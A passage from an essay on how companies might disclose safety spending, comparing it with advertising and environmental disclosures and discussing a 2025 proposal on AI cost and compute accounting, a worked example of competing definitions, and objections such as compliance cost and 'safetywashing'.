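| Advertising | Accounting standard-setters | Expense for the year | Yes, in the notes | Meta: $2.06bn in 2024 |
| Environmental control facilities | SEC named it, companies define it | Expected capital spending | No | ExxonMobil: about $5bn in 2019, on a wider definition |
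| Sustainable activities | EU law | Shares of revenue and spending | No | Ørsted: about 99% of capital spending |
| Safety and security | Meta | Never fully specified | No | Meta: more than $5bn in 2021 |

Accounts can show spending by purpose. Someone other than the company defines the first and third categories, and companies must report them every year. Meta's safety budget has neither an outside definition nor a yearly reporting requirement. Pollution control falls in between, because the SEC requires a figure but leaves the definition open. Two oil companies' figures are therefore comparable only to the extent that both follow the same industry guidelines.

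The duty to report matters as much as the definition. An advertiser has to publish its total even in bad years, alongside the totals for the two previous years. Meta chose when to disclose its safety spending, usually when it was responding to criticism, and it could switch from a yearly budget to a running total, which can only go up. Anthropic had a similar freedom when it singled out its donation-matching charges.

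### A 2025 attempt at a definition

Nobody has written an accounting definition of safety spending, but Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, tackled a neighbouring problem. Some laws and proposals apply only to models whose development used more than a certain amount of money or computing. The United States, for example, set a threshold of 10^26 calculations in an export rule of 2025. A developer near the line then has a reason to count as little as possible, so the proposal offers seven principles for what to count and how to report it:

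1. Count everything spent on developing a model, including failed attempts.
2. Leave out free, open resources that other people made.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that someone can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for computing.
7. Update the rules regularly.

The first principle responds to a common way of understating costs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of under $6m for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 was trained partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1, whose training cost the $6m excluded. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would let developers ignore discarded branches of a project.

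The third principle comes closest to a definition of safety spending. It would exempt filtering child abuse material out of training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The exemption is meant to keep a developer from crossing a regulatory threshold because it tested more carefully. But it covers only work that does not also make the model more capable, and the developer has to justify each claim in its report. A regulator would therefore receive something like an itemised list of safety work, although the proposal does not ask developers to publish it.

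Even this careful version omits costs that someone looking for a safety budget would expect to see. It excludes human labour from development, so safety researchers' salaries would not count. It also excludes operations, which presumably covers the filters that run after release. Different definitions give very different answers for the invented developer, under two extra assumptions marked in the table.

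| What counts as safety spending | $m |
| --- | ---: |
| Work mainly to prevent harm, plus protecting the company's own computers (assume $250m) | 850 |
| Work mainly to prevent harm | 600 |
| Safety research only | 350 |
| Computing for safety research | 150 |
| The part of that computing that adds nothing to capabilities (assume 60%) | 90 |

All of these definitions are defensible, but the largest resulting figure is more than nine times the smallest. Meta's phrase "safety and security" suggests a definition like the one in the first row. A rule-maker would also have to decide how to treat basic research that later ends up in a product. Casper and colleagues accept that no wording will fully remove this grey area.

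### Objections to a required safety category

Companies would object first to the cost. A developer would have to label its computing jobs by purpose and ask staff to record their time, and an auditor would want evidence for both. Meta evidently had some internal count, or it could not have announced $5bn, but a figure for an earnings call needs far less support than one in the notes to the accounts. The cost would be hardest for small developers to bear. Rule-makers could exempt them, allow estimates as the FASB does for the 2027 breakdowns, or ask only about teams that work on safety full time. With those concessions the cost looks manageable, since the largest developers already track their computing closely.

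Safety spending is harder to separate out when safety work is mixed with other product work. In 2021 Facebook said it had moved safety and security specialists into its product teams so that they could deal with problems during design. When it launched Live Audio Rooms, it barred repeat rule-breakers from creating rooms and let hosts remove people. There is no natural way to decide how much of the engineers' time on that product was safety work. A rule limited to full-time safety teams would avoid the question, but a company that had built safety into ordinary engineering, which is arguably the better approach, would report less spending.

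Safety spending also overlaps with spending on other aims. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* gives a separate total of more than $8bn since 2019 for the company's privacy programme and says over 3,000 people work mainly on privacy. Adding this to the $20bn might count some security engineers twice. Blocking fake accounts protects users from fraud and also assures advertisers that they are paying to reach real people. A published definition with fixed rules for shared costs would make such figures consistent from year to year, but not necessarily correct.

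I don't think we should dismiss the risk of relabelling. Advertising disclosures offer little reassurance about it, because few companies gain by exaggerating their advertising spending.

A high safety figure, by contrast, would please regulators, customers and many job applicants. If the invented developer reclassified 5% of its other research, about $230m, as safety, its safety figure would rise by nearly 40% with no change in anyone's work. Casper and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", or presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. Their exemption would also tempt developers to do this, because a developer could get under a threshold by calling more of its work safety.

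An auditor could check that the developer applied its definition consistently and really used the hours and computing it reported. But most auditors would need outside experts to judge whether an experiment mainly served safety. The EU Taxonomy reduces this problem by testing activities against technical criteria, such as a data centre's energy practices, so the company's intentions matter less. A safety rule could similarly list specific activities, such as tests for biological weapons risks before release, but it would miss new kinds of safety work until someone updated the list.

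People might also read the figure as a measure of how safe a company's products are. On the 2019 press call, Facebook estimated that 5 to 6 of every 10,000 content views on its main service included adult nudity that broke its rules, down from 12 to 14 a year earlier. It also said its systems found 80% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 68% in its previous report, and had begun deleting some posts without a human reviewer. A developer that automated its misuse reviews in the same way could report lower safety spending in a year when its protection improved.
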